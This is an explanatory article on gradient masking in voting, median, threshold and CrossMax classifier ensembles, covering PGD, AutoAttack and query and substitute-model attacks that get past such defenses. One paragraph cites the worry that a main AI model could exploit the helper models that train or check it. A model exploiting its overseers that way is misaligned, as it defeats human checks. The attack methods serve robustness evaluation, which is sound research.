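# Voting, median and threshold ensembles as gradient masking, and the query attacks that get past it

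## Adversarial examples, ensembles and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini shows a classifier that correctly labels a photograph of a tabby cat with 88% confidence, but labels a second version that people can't distinguish from the first as guacamole with 99% confidence. One defense that researchers have tried is the ensemble, which uses several classifiers in place of one. Each member receives the input, and a combination rule turns the members' outputs into a single answer. The rule may be a mean of their scores, a majority vote, a median, or a threshold that returns "no decision" (the null label) when too few members agree.

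The usual attacks find adversarial examples by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the classifier's error fastest. Combining an ensemble's outputs by vote, median or threshold can leave the attacker with no gradient or a misleading one, which researchers call gradient masking. The attack then fails even where adversarial examples exist, and the ensemble looks robust. Query attacks, which use only a classifier's outputs, can sometimes find the examples that the gradient attack missed. Distinguishing a robust ensemble from one that only looks robust requires being exact about what the attacker may do and what a failed attack means.

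### Scores, budgets and access

An image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class, so it is positive when the classifier is right. A loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The most common loss is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where y is the correct class.

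Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples relative to an image x that the classifier correctly labels as y. An image x′ is adversarial for x if it is a valid image, it is within distance ε of x, and the classifier gives its largest logit to a class other than y. The limit ε is the perturbation budget.

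Most of the results below measure distance with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value in the image. The test images usually come from CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual budget is ε = 8/255. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each one up or down by as much as 8 steps, about 3% of the range. (Some papers rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1 and write the budget as 0.031.) People can hardly see changes of this size. Even an attacker who used only the full 8 steps, up or down, would have 2^3,072 candidates per image, too many to check.

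The threat model specifies what the attacker may do, including both the budget and the attacker's access to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, its weights and the defense, but not the outcome of random choices the classifier makes at test time. A black-box attacker does not have the weights, but can submit inputs and read the outputs (a query attack) or build adversarial examples on another model and hope that they carry over (a transfer attack). A white-box attacker can also do both, so in principle white-box attacks should never do worse than black-box ones.

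### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It reverses the roles of training. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on fixed images, while PGD holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual yardstick. In the ℓ∞ case it works like this:

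1. Pick a random starting point inside the budget, by shifting each value of the image by some amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network on the current image and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every input value.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry of the gradient, and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction. Every value has its own separate allowance under ℓ∞, so the size of the entry does not matter for the direction of steepest increase.
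4. Project: clip any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of iterations, then check whether the predicted class has changed. If it has not, the attacker can restart from another random point.

One iteration, with Π for the projection, is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign ∇ₓL(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ).

On the 0–255 scale, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8 and seven steps of size 2. Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 117 and its gradient stays positive. The first five steps raise it to 127. The sixth raises it to 129, which is more than 8 above 120, so the projection returns it to 128. The seventh step also ends at 128.

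A network with only ordinary training offers little resistance to this kind of attack. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one such network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single large gradient step with a budget of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale. Mądry and colleagues proposed adversarial training, which runs PGD on the training images throughout training and teaches the network to classify the results correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. The same network's accuracy fell as the attack took more steps, to 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty.

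They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they conjectured that an attack that uses only gradients will not find much better maxima than PGD. The conjecture is plausible for the networks they studied, whose loss PGD could climb reliably, but it gives no assurance about a classifier whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

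### Robust accuracy is a minimum

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation within the budget. For n test images xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ, and a classifier f that returns a class,

RA(ε) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ],

where xᵢ + δ must be a valid image and the bracket is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The minimum means that a single bad perturbation anywhere in the allowed set brings an image's contribution to zero. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, put the same quantity another way: it is the share of images for which the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier is larger than ε.

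An attack evaluates the bracket at only a few of the allowed points. The minimum over those points cannot be lower than the minimum over all allowed points, so the accuracy after an attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. An attack that fools the classifier on an image proves that the classifier is not robust there, but when an attack fails, the image may be safe or the attack may have missed the points that would fool the classifier. Athalye and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, since one working attack is enough to break a defense, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can work. Scionis and colleagues note that a high score may reflect a strong defense or a weak attack, and that a fixed set of attacks cannot distinguish the two.

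Carlini's talk describes an extreme case, a defense that had appeared at a leading computer security conference and whose classifier had 92% accuracy on clean images. When Carlini ran the defenders' own attack on a subset of the data, accuracy rose to 100%. Carlini then reversed the sign of the step, a one-character change in the code, and accuracy dropped to 5%.

Only a proof can give a lower bound on a network's robustness. Zhang and colleagues built an MNIST network and verified that at least 93.32% of test images are safe at a perturbation budget of 0.3. The attacks of Croce and Hein left 93.96% correctly classified, so the true figure is known to within one percentage point. Most defenses have no such proof, so their reported robustness depends entirely on how good the attacks were.

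### What AutoAttack runs

Because so much depends on the attack, Croce and Hein put together a fixed battery called AutoAttack, which anyone can run without tuning it to the model. They call it an ensemble too, but it is an ensemble of attacks. The standard version has four parts:

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and goes back to the best point so far.
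- **Targeted APGD-DLR** is the same procedure with a different loss, and pushes the image toward each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- **Targeted FAB** uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradient. It makes random changes, keeps those that help according to the returned scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

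AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as lost if any of them fools the classifier on it. Three are white-box attacks, which get 100 iterations per run, and the fourth, Square, is a query attack.

The second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, p_y is so close to 1 that the gradient rounds to zero on a computer. A designer can cause this by multiplying all logits by a large constant, which changes no predictions. The DLR loss divides the margin by a difference between two logits, so the constant cancels out.

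Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Four of their CIFAR-10 results show how much measured robustness can depend on the attack. These results are for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and for defenses by Pang, Xiao, Atzmon and their respective colleagues.

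| Defense | No attack | APGD-CE | APGD-DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

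*Accuracy in percent; ε = 8/255 or 0.031.*

An evaluator who ran only APGD-CE on the model of Pang and colleagues would have reported 89% robust accuracy, when the true figure is zero. On the model of Xiao and colleagues, FAB did not fool the classifier on any image, and Square did better than every gradient attack. Square uses the least information and should do worse, so this result is one of the usual signs of gradient masking. The network of Mądry and colleagues has informative gradients, and there Square was the weakest of the four attacks by more than eight points. An evaluation therefore needs both gradient attacks and attacks like Square that don't use gradients.

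Randomized classifiers need separate treatment because they may label the same image differently on two runs. In their paper, Croce and Hein (2020) averaged 20 gradients for each APGD step and modified Square to accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the classifier. They left out FAB because it returns points on or very near the boundary between two classes, where a little randomness undoes the attack. The option for randomized models in their released code, *AutoAttack*, also leaves out Square and runs only the two APGD attacks, so anyone who uses it on a randomized ensemble runs no query attack. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found this option weaker than the standard version against defenses that transform the input at random.

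AutoAttack is still the common standard, although stronger combinations exist. Scionis and colleagues built sets of attacks that matched or beat it on up to 10 of 13 defenses under ℓ∞. Progress as measured by AutoAttack has been slow. The best CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein listed in 2020 had a robust accuracy of 65.88% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed 98 models from a public leaderboard at the same budget and found a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a best of 75.28%. By comparison, the best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unmodified images right.

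### The hope placed in ensembles

Single networks were far from robust, so it was natural to try combining several. The simplest argument for doing so assumes that their errors are independent. If each of three networks is wrong on a random 10% of inputs, independently of the others, then two or more are wrong on only 2.8% of inputs, and a majority vote is right on the rest.

The same idea appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. In October 2016 Paul Christiano posed two problems. The first, "reliability amplification", is whether several copies of a system that occasionally fails can deliberate and vote so that the group fails far less often. The second, "security amplification", is whether a combination of copies can make the inputs that cause failure harder to find. The answer matters because, as *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*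 (2023) argues, many alignment schemes use helper models to train or check a main model, and these schemes fail if the main model can exploit the helpers.

The arithmetic of independent errors does not apply to adversarial examples, because the attacker chooses the input. For each image, every member has its own set of perturbations that fool it, and the ensemble's robustness depends on how these sets overlap. With three members and two classes, a majority vote is wrong only when a perturbation fools at least two members. An attacker might therefore be able to fool each member separately on every image but never fool the vote, provided that no single perturbation fools two members at once.

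In practice the sets do overlap. Mądry and colleagues measured the overlap using two separately trained copies of their CIFAR-10 network. Seven-step PGD on the first copy cut its accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Images made by running PGD on the second copy cut the first copy's accuracy to 64.2%, about 60% of the drop from the direct attack. Images made on a copy with ordinary training lowered it only to 86.0%. An optimistic reading is that members which differ enough will not share their mistakes. There is also some evidence that mixing unlike members has other benefits. Of the 98 models that Bunzel analyzed, MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a non-robust one, gave up the least accuracy on unmodified images.

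Transfer results overstate an ensemble's robustness, however, because they come from an attacker who targets one member and relies on the same perturbation fooling the others. A white-box attacker can add up the losses of all the members and run PGD on the sum to find one perturbation that fools enough of them. The combination rule does not affect which perturbations fool each member. But if the attacker instead runs PGD on the ensemble's final output, the gradient also has to pass through that rule.

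## How voting, median and threshold rules block the gradient

An ensemble of M members produces M logits for every class. Write zₘ(c) for the logit that member m gives to class c, and S(c) for the ensemble's score for that class after the combination rule. Both depend on the image x. By the chain rule, the gradient of the ensemble's score is a weighted sum of the members' gradients:

∇S(c) = Σₘ Σⱼ [∂S(c)/∂zₘ(j)] · ∇zₘ(j).

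The gradients ∇zₘ(j) come from ordinary networks, and combining the networks does not change them. The rule determines only the weights in brackets. An ensemble can therefore give PGD no useful gradient even though each member would be easy to attack alone.

### The mean

The mean of the logits is S(c) = (1/M) Σₘ zₘ(c), where zₘ(c) is member m's logit for class c. Its gradient ∇S(c) is the average of the members' gradients, so an attacker who runs PGD on the output gets information about every member at every step.

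Some ensembles average the softmax probabilities instead. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) uses two rules, this one and a majority vote. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). If a member gives a class a probability of 0.9999, its gradient is therefore multiplied by about 0.0001, so very confident members contribute almost nothing to the ensemble's gradient. The rule is still smooth, and an attacker can avoid the problem by averaging the logits.

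When an ensemble averages logits, nothing limits the influence of a single member. In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) attacked the summed logits of three adversarially trained networks. Summing gives the same prediction as averaging. The ensemble's accuracy fell to 51.9%. On the same attacked images, two of the members were still right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, while the third was right only 48.8% of the time. Most of the images fooled just one member, whose large wrong logits outweighed the other two. A vote or a median would have limited that member's influence.

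### Votes and thresholds are flat

In a majority vote, each member first picks its own class, Fₘ = argmaxⱼ zₘ(j). The rule then counts the votes,

V(c) = Σₘ 1[Fₘ = c],

and outputs the class with the largest count. Consider an image on which no member has a tie for first place. Logits change continuously with the image, so each member's top class stays on top under any sufficiently small change. No vote changes, so V(c) is constant around that image and its gradient is exactly zero. The count does jump where a member switches class, and there the derivative does not exist, but these boundaries are thin surfaces that a randomly chosen image has essentially no chance of hitting. Devvrit and colleagues write that the gradient of a voting ensemble does not exist. It would be more exact to call it zero almost everywhere, though the attacker gains nothing from the difference.

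PGD steps by the sign of the gradient, which is zero when the gradient is zero. The image therefore stays at its random starting point however many steps the attacker allows, so a 100-step attack only adds random noise once.

Replacing the vote with a finer count does not restore the gradient. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) uses a Borda count, in which every member ranks all the classes and a class earns one point for each class ranked below it. With two classes, this is the same as a majority vote. *REGroup* ranks 1,000 classes ten times, using two rankings from each of five layers of a network, so a class can earn from 0 to 9,990 points. The steps are smaller and closer together than in a vote, but the count is still flat between them. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) calls ranking "outright pathological" because its derivative is zero almost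 everywhere.

With an agreement threshold κ, the ensemble outputs class c if V(c) ≥ κ, and the null label ⊥ if no class gets that many votes. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) defines its ensemble this way and sets κ = M in its experiments, so the output is the null label if even one member's prediction differs from the rest. The rule creates a region between the classes, the buffer zone, which an attacker has to cross to get from the right class to a wrong one. The output depends on the image only through the vote counts, so its gradient is also zero almost everywhere.

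The null label also affects what counts as a successful attack. Mahmood and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the defense outputs a wrong class, so a null label on an attacked image is a success for the defense. It is a failure under robust accuracy as defined above, which requires the correct class.

Requiring unanimity also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. In the earlier example of three members with independent 10% error rates, all three are right on only 72.9% of inputs, and a unanimous ensemble returns the null label on nearly all of the rest. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues found that a unanimous ensemble of four lost 12 percentage points of accuracy on unmodified images, and that their best transfer attack succeeded on 14% of the images the ensemble had classified correctly. With eight members, the loss was 17 points and the attack succeeded on 7%. The loss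 is much smaller when the task is easy. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) used unanimous voting to classify the bubbles on ballots as blank or filled, and its two-member ensemble got every validation image right.

Some designs mix a flat rule with a smooth one. In *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), the members specialize in different classes. A vote selects the members that agree on the winning class, and the ensemble averages only their predictions. It rejects the input if the resulting confidence is below 0.5. The average has an ordinary gradient while the selection stays the same, but because the selection is flat, the gradient doesn't show how close a member is to joining or leaving the group.

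### A median passes on one member's gradient

A per-class median works on the scores rather than the votes. For each class, it sorts the M logits and takes the middle one. The k-th highest score is the general form, with k = 1 for the maximum and k = (M + 1)/2 for the median of an odd number of members. If a is the member whose logit holds that place, then

S(c) = zₐ(c) and ∇S(c) = ∇zₐ(c).

Member a, whose output is the median, has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0. The gradient is generally nonzero and is correct within a small enough neighborhood. However, it describes only one member, and as soon as another member's output becomes the median, the gradient switches to that member's, which may point in a completely different direction. The median member can also differ from class to class.

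Blondel, Teboul and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking*, explain why the median's gradient differs from a vote's. Sorting returns the values in a new order. It is piecewise linear, and where there are no ties its matrix of derivatives is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in each row and zeros elsewhere. Ranking returns only positions, which stay constant until two values swap. A median is taken from the sorted values, so it has a nonzero gradient, whereas a Borda count uses only the positions, so its gradient is zero between swaps. Blondel and colleagues also built smoothed versions of sorting with an adjustable smoothing strength. As the strength goes to zero, these versions return the exact sorted values. As it grows, the kinks become fewer and, in one of the two versions, every output approaches the mean.

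In PyTorch, only the element that equals the median receives a gradient, as a reply in the forum thread *Backward function of median* explains. When the number of elements is even, *torch.median* returns the lower of the two middle values instead of averaging them, so even an ensemble of ten gets its gradient for each class from one member. An evaluator gets no warning of this from the code, because the attack runs normally, the gradients are nonzero and the image changes. With a vote, a check for zero gradients would reveal the problem immediately.

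### Three members on a line

A small example shows both failures. Suppose that there are two classes and that the attacker can change only one number, x, which starts at 0 and may move by up to 0.7 in either direction. The three members have these margins:

- A: 0.4 − 2x
- B: 0.6 − x
- C: 0.5 + 0.5x

Suppose each member gives the correct class a logit of half its margin and the wrong class a logit of minus half its margin. The ensemble's margin is then the median or the mean of the three members' margins. The attacker wants to bring the ensemble's margin below zero.

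| x | A | B | C | Vote (right–wrong) | Median | Mean | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 3–0 | 0.80 | 0.67 | correct |
| −0.04 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 3–0 | 0.48 | 0.53 | correct |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 3–0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | correct |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 3–0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | correct |
| 0.40 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 2–1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | null |
| 0.70 | −1.00 | −0.10 | 0.85 | 1–2 | −0.10 | −0.08 | null |

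Moving right makes A wrong above 0.2 and B wrong above 0.6. C is right over the whole range.

The mean is 0.5 − 0.83x, so its slope is −0.83 everywhere. An attacker who follows the slope downhill increases x and gets a wrong answer once x passes 0.6.

The vote is 3–0 at the start and stays 3–0 until x reaches 0.2. Its slope is 0, so the attacker stays put.

At the start, the median is C's margin, which has a slope of +0.5, so the attacker moves left. At x = −0.04, A's margin rises above C's and becomes the median, with a slope of −2 to the left of that point. The median has a local minimum of 0.48 there, so an attacker who takes small steps stops. With fixed steps of 0.1, the attack alternates between 0 and −0.1 indefinitely. The wrong answer lies to the right, beyond a rise of only 0.03, which is enough to keep the attacker away. The median peaks at 0.53 at x = 0.067, where B's margin takes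 over, and then falls all the way to the wrong answer.

The vote and the median are both wrong exactly when x is above 0.6. They are wrong on the same inputs whenever there are two classes and an odd number of members, because the median margin is negative exactly when more than half of the members are wrong. The mean also crosses zero at 0.6, but only because of the numbers in this example. The three ensembles are therefore equally robust here at any budget up to 0.7, but an attacker who starts at 0 and follows the gradient would break only the one that uses the mean.

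The unanimity rule never outputs the wrong class in this range, because C never changes its vote. But the rule outputs the null label for every x above 0.2. An attacker who only wants to prevent the correct answer therefore needs a third of the change needed to make the vote output the wrong class.

Random restarts would solve the attacker's problem in one dimension but would practically never help with an image, which has many more. In one dimension, about 45% of the allowed range lies to the right of 0.067, where the median slopes toward the wrong answer, and each restart takes little compute. Even against the vote, 7% of random starts land directly in the wrong region. For an image, suppose x is the average of changes to 3,072 color values, each of which can move by up to 0.7. The attacker can still reach x = 0.7 by moving all of them together, but independent random changes mostly cancel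 out, and their average has a standard deviation of only about 0.007. The point 0.067 is then nine standard deviations from zero, and 0.6 is more than eighty.

### CrossMax

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed a median-type rule specifically for ensembles under attack, which they call CrossMax. Its members can be separate networks, or they can be simple classifiers that read the intermediate layers of one network, in which case the result is a self-ensemble. The algorithm has four lines:

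1. For each member, subtract its highest logit from all its logits: uₘ(c) = zₘ(c) − maxⱼ zₘ(j). Every member's top class now has a score of 0 and its other classes have negative scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any member gives it: wₘ(c) = uₘ(c) − maxₗ uₗ(c). The highest score in every class is now 0.
3. For each class, take the median of wₘ(c) over the members. A self-ensemble takes the k-th highest score instead, because its early layers are less accurate than its late ones. The released code uses k = 3.
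4. Return these scores. The prediction is the class with the highest one.

Suppose an attacker has strongly fooled the third of three members but has had little effect on the other two. Each cell below gives the original logit, followed by its values after the first and second subtractions.

| | Correct class | Attacker's class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 6 → 0 → 0 | 3 → −3 → −3 | 1 → −5 → −1 |
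| Member 2 | 7 → 0 → 0 | 2 → −5 → −5 | 3 → −4 → 0 |
| Member 3 | 2 → −12 → −12 | 14 → 0 → 0 | 1 → −13 → −9 |
| Mean of the original logits | 5.0 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −3 | −1 |

A single logit of 14 makes the mean output the attacker's class, while CrossMax outputs the correct class and would still do so if that logit were 1,000.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from Vickrey auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders cannot lower the price they pay by bidding less, so they have no reason to misstate what the item is worth to them. The members of an ensemble correspond to the bidders, and using the second-highest or k-th highest score for each class limits the effect of a single member that is wrong and overconfident.

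The first subtraction removes any constant added to all of a member's logits. Such a constant doesn't change the member's prediction or the prediction of a mean, but it can change which member holds the middle place in a median. The second subtraction is meant to make a class win through consistent scores from many members instead of one outlier. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested each combination at a budget of 4/255. Robust accuracy was 22% with both subtractions in this order, 0% with both in the reverse order, 4% with only the first, 0% with only the second and 4% with neither. But their main comparison of combination rules used only the two APGD attacks, so CrossMax's higher score could mean either that it leaves fewer adversarial examples or that it makes them harder for those attacks to find.

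The algorithm itself gives a reason to suspect the second. In the median version with an odd number of members, if more than half of the members put the correct class first, each of those members has a score of 0 for it after the first line. The second line leaves those zeros unchanged, so the median is also 0. Every other class has a negative score, barring exact ties. CrossMax therefore outputs the majority's choice whenever there is a majority, and the correct class's score stays at exactly 0, with zero gradient, until half or more of the members no longer put that class first.

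The gradient then has to come from the wrong classes. The score of a wrong class is the middle member's u for that class minus the highest member's u. An attacker can raise this score by bringing the middle member closer to the wrong class, which helps the attack, or by pushing the highest member further away from it, which undoes progress on the member that was easiest to fool.

In the three-member example, this makes the gradient worse than the plain median's. At the start, the CrossMax margin is C's margin minus A's, or 0.1 + 2.5x, so its slope is +2.5, five times as steep as the median's and also in the wrong direction. The attacker again stops at x = −0.04, where the margin touches zero at a single tied point and rises on both sides. To the right, the margin climbs from 0.1 to 0.4 at x = 0.2 before falling, so the barrier is 0.3 high instead of 0.03. The wrong region is still x above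 0.6, as for the vote.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan see the switching between members as an advantage. When the attacker tries to raise the k-th highest score, a different member takes that place, which they compare to a game of cat and mouse. The switching obstructs an attacker who follows the gradient, but by itself it removes no adversarial examples. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients by accident, because replacing the final step with a mean lowered the measured robustness without destroying it. That test is weak evidence because it kept the two subtractions, each of which contains a maximum that switches abruptly in the same way. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, later found that CrossMax does mask gradients.

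## Gradient masking and the critique of obfuscated gradients

The term "gradient masking", which Zhang and colleagues applied to CrossMax, dates from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016). The paper used it for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients, such as a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The classifier's output, like that of a vote, is constant almost everywhere.

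Papernot and colleagues got past such defenses with a substitute model. The attacker collects about a hundred images, queries the target for their labels and trains a network on them. The attacker then shifts the images in directions that change the substitute's output, queries the target for new labels and retrains. The substitute develops decision boundaries similar to the target's but has an ordinary gradient, and adversarial examples made on it often fool the target too. With 800 queries and a perturbation budget of 0.3 on handwritten digits, a model hosted by Amazon misclassified 96% of the adversarial examples and one hosted by Google misclassified 89%.

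Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, at the time one of the most successful defenses, which trains a second network on the probabilities that a first one outputs. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature T, and the finished network omits the division. As *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) explains, this multiplies the inputs to the softmax by T, which makes the cross-entropy gradient disappear. A one-step gradient attack on the distilled network failed, but the same attack computed on a substitute model worked at every temperature they tried.

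Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, explained the flaw in gradient masking with a thought experiment that also applies to voting. Suppose a classifier that used to output "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now outputs only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient. But the classifier still gives every image the same label as before, so all its errors remain, although the attacker has fewer clues about where they are.

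Training can produce gradient masking even if nobody designs it into the model. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) notes that this can happen fairly easily when the only goal is to resist attacks. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network trained on one-step attacks, which classified 77% of images correctly after a one-step attack at 8/255 and none after PGD.

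### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues introduced "obfuscated gradients" for the narrower case in which the design of a defense necessarily causes masking. They distinguish three kinds:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. The defense may contain a step without a derivative, it may be numerically unstable, or its derivative may exist but not lead to a high loss.
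- Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time, which give a different gradient on each run.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, usually repeated evaluations of a network, along which the derivative shrinks toward zero or grows out of control.

The combination rules fit into this scheme as follows.

| Combination rule | Gradient | Kind |
|---|---|---|
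| Mean of logits | Average of the members' gradients | Not obfuscated |
| Mean of probabilities | Rounds to zero if the members are extremely confident | Shattered in that case |
| Vote, Borda count, agreement threshold | Zero almost everywhere | Shattered (missing) |
| Median, k-th highest score, CrossMax | Correct only nearby; switches between members | Shattered (misleading) |
| Any rule with noise added at test time | Different on each run | Stochastic |

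A vote's gradient is zero because of a single flat step at the end, so it is not a vanishing gradient, which results from a long chain of computations.

Some ensembles mask the gradient through both randomness and the rule that combines their outputs. *CEAR* (2026) takes a vote among several networks and adds noise to their logits with the stated aim of obfuscating gradients. The defense of Fort and Lakshminarayanan applies random noise and color changes to the image before CrossMax combines the outputs. When Zhang and colleagues held the random choices fixed, the loss surface became much smoother, but a large local minimum remained. They concluded that the randomness and the combination rule both mask the gradient.

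### The 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, to see how common the problem was. All nine claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

| Defense | Method | Kind | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues | Encodes each color value as a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
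| Guo and colleagues | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | Shattered | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Detects attacks from an image's distance to its neighbors | Shattered | 5% |
| Dhillon and colleagues | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Xie and colleagues | Resizes and pads the image at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Song and colleagues | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
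| Samangouei and colleagues | Replaces the image with a generative model's closest output | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

*Each defense without added adversarial training. The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking.*

Athalye and colleagues report that their attacks completely circumvented the first six defenses and partly circumvented the last. The other two papers, one of them by Mądry and colleagues, used adversarial training, and the attacks did not disprove either paper's claims.

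A defense that masks gradients can also weaken adversarial training, which needs a strong attack to generate its training images. Buckman and colleagues combined their encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% with a new attack, well below the 47% they measured for adversarial training alone.

### Why a failed gradient attack is not evidence

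The critique rests on a short argument:

1. Whether an adversarial example exists depends only on the class that the classifier returns for each input within the budget.
2. A defense can remove the gradient while hardly changing those classes.
3. A gradient attack on such a defense fails whether or not adversarial examples exist, so its failure is no evidence of robustness.

The first premise follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which does not involve gradients. For the second, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe an otherwise undefended network that rounds its logits extremely finely. Suppose it rounds them to the nearest 0.0001. Each logit moves by at most 0.00005, so the margin changes by at most 0.0001. Any perturbation that brought the original margin below −0.0001 therefore still fools the network. But the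 rounded logits are constant between jumps, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays at its starting point. An evaluator who ran only PGD would wrongly conclude that the rounding had made the network highly robust. An attacker could still estimate the slope by comparing outputs at points far enough apart, or remove the rounding step.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) makes the same point with rounding at the input. The function h(x) = ceil(cx)/c rounds each pixel value up to a multiple of 1/c, which makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. With c = 255, the rounded image has about the precision that image files have anyway. The paper criticizes CLEVER, a score that uses gradients at sampled points to estimate how large a perturbation must be to fool a network. With this rounding, all the sampled gradients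 would be zero, so CLEVER would rate the network as highly robust. A score that depends on the same gradients as an attack therefore has the same problem.

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. PGD fails against the rounded network whether or not the network is robust, so its failure is not evidence of robustness. Against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, PGD finds many of the adversarial examples that exist, so a failure there is some evidence of robustness.

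A hard vote always masks its gradient, but it may also be more robust than its members. Unlike fine rounding, which leaves almost every prediction unchanged, a vote can return a different class from the mean or from any one member, and this may remove some adversarial examples. Showing that a voting ensemble masks gradients is therefore not enough to tell whether it is robust. The important question is how much of its measured robustness remains under attacks that don't need the ensemble's own gradient.

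### Two repairs for an attacker with full access

For shattered gradients, Athalye and colleagues introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes two passes through a network. The forward pass computes the output layer by layer, and the backward pass multiplies the layers' derivatives together, from the output back to the input. If one layer f has no useful derivative, the attacker chooses a smooth function g that is close to f, and then does the following:

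1. Run the forward pass with the real f.
2. On the backward pass, use the derivative of g in place of the derivative of f.
3. Take a PGD step with the resulting gradient, test the new image on the real classifier, and repeat.

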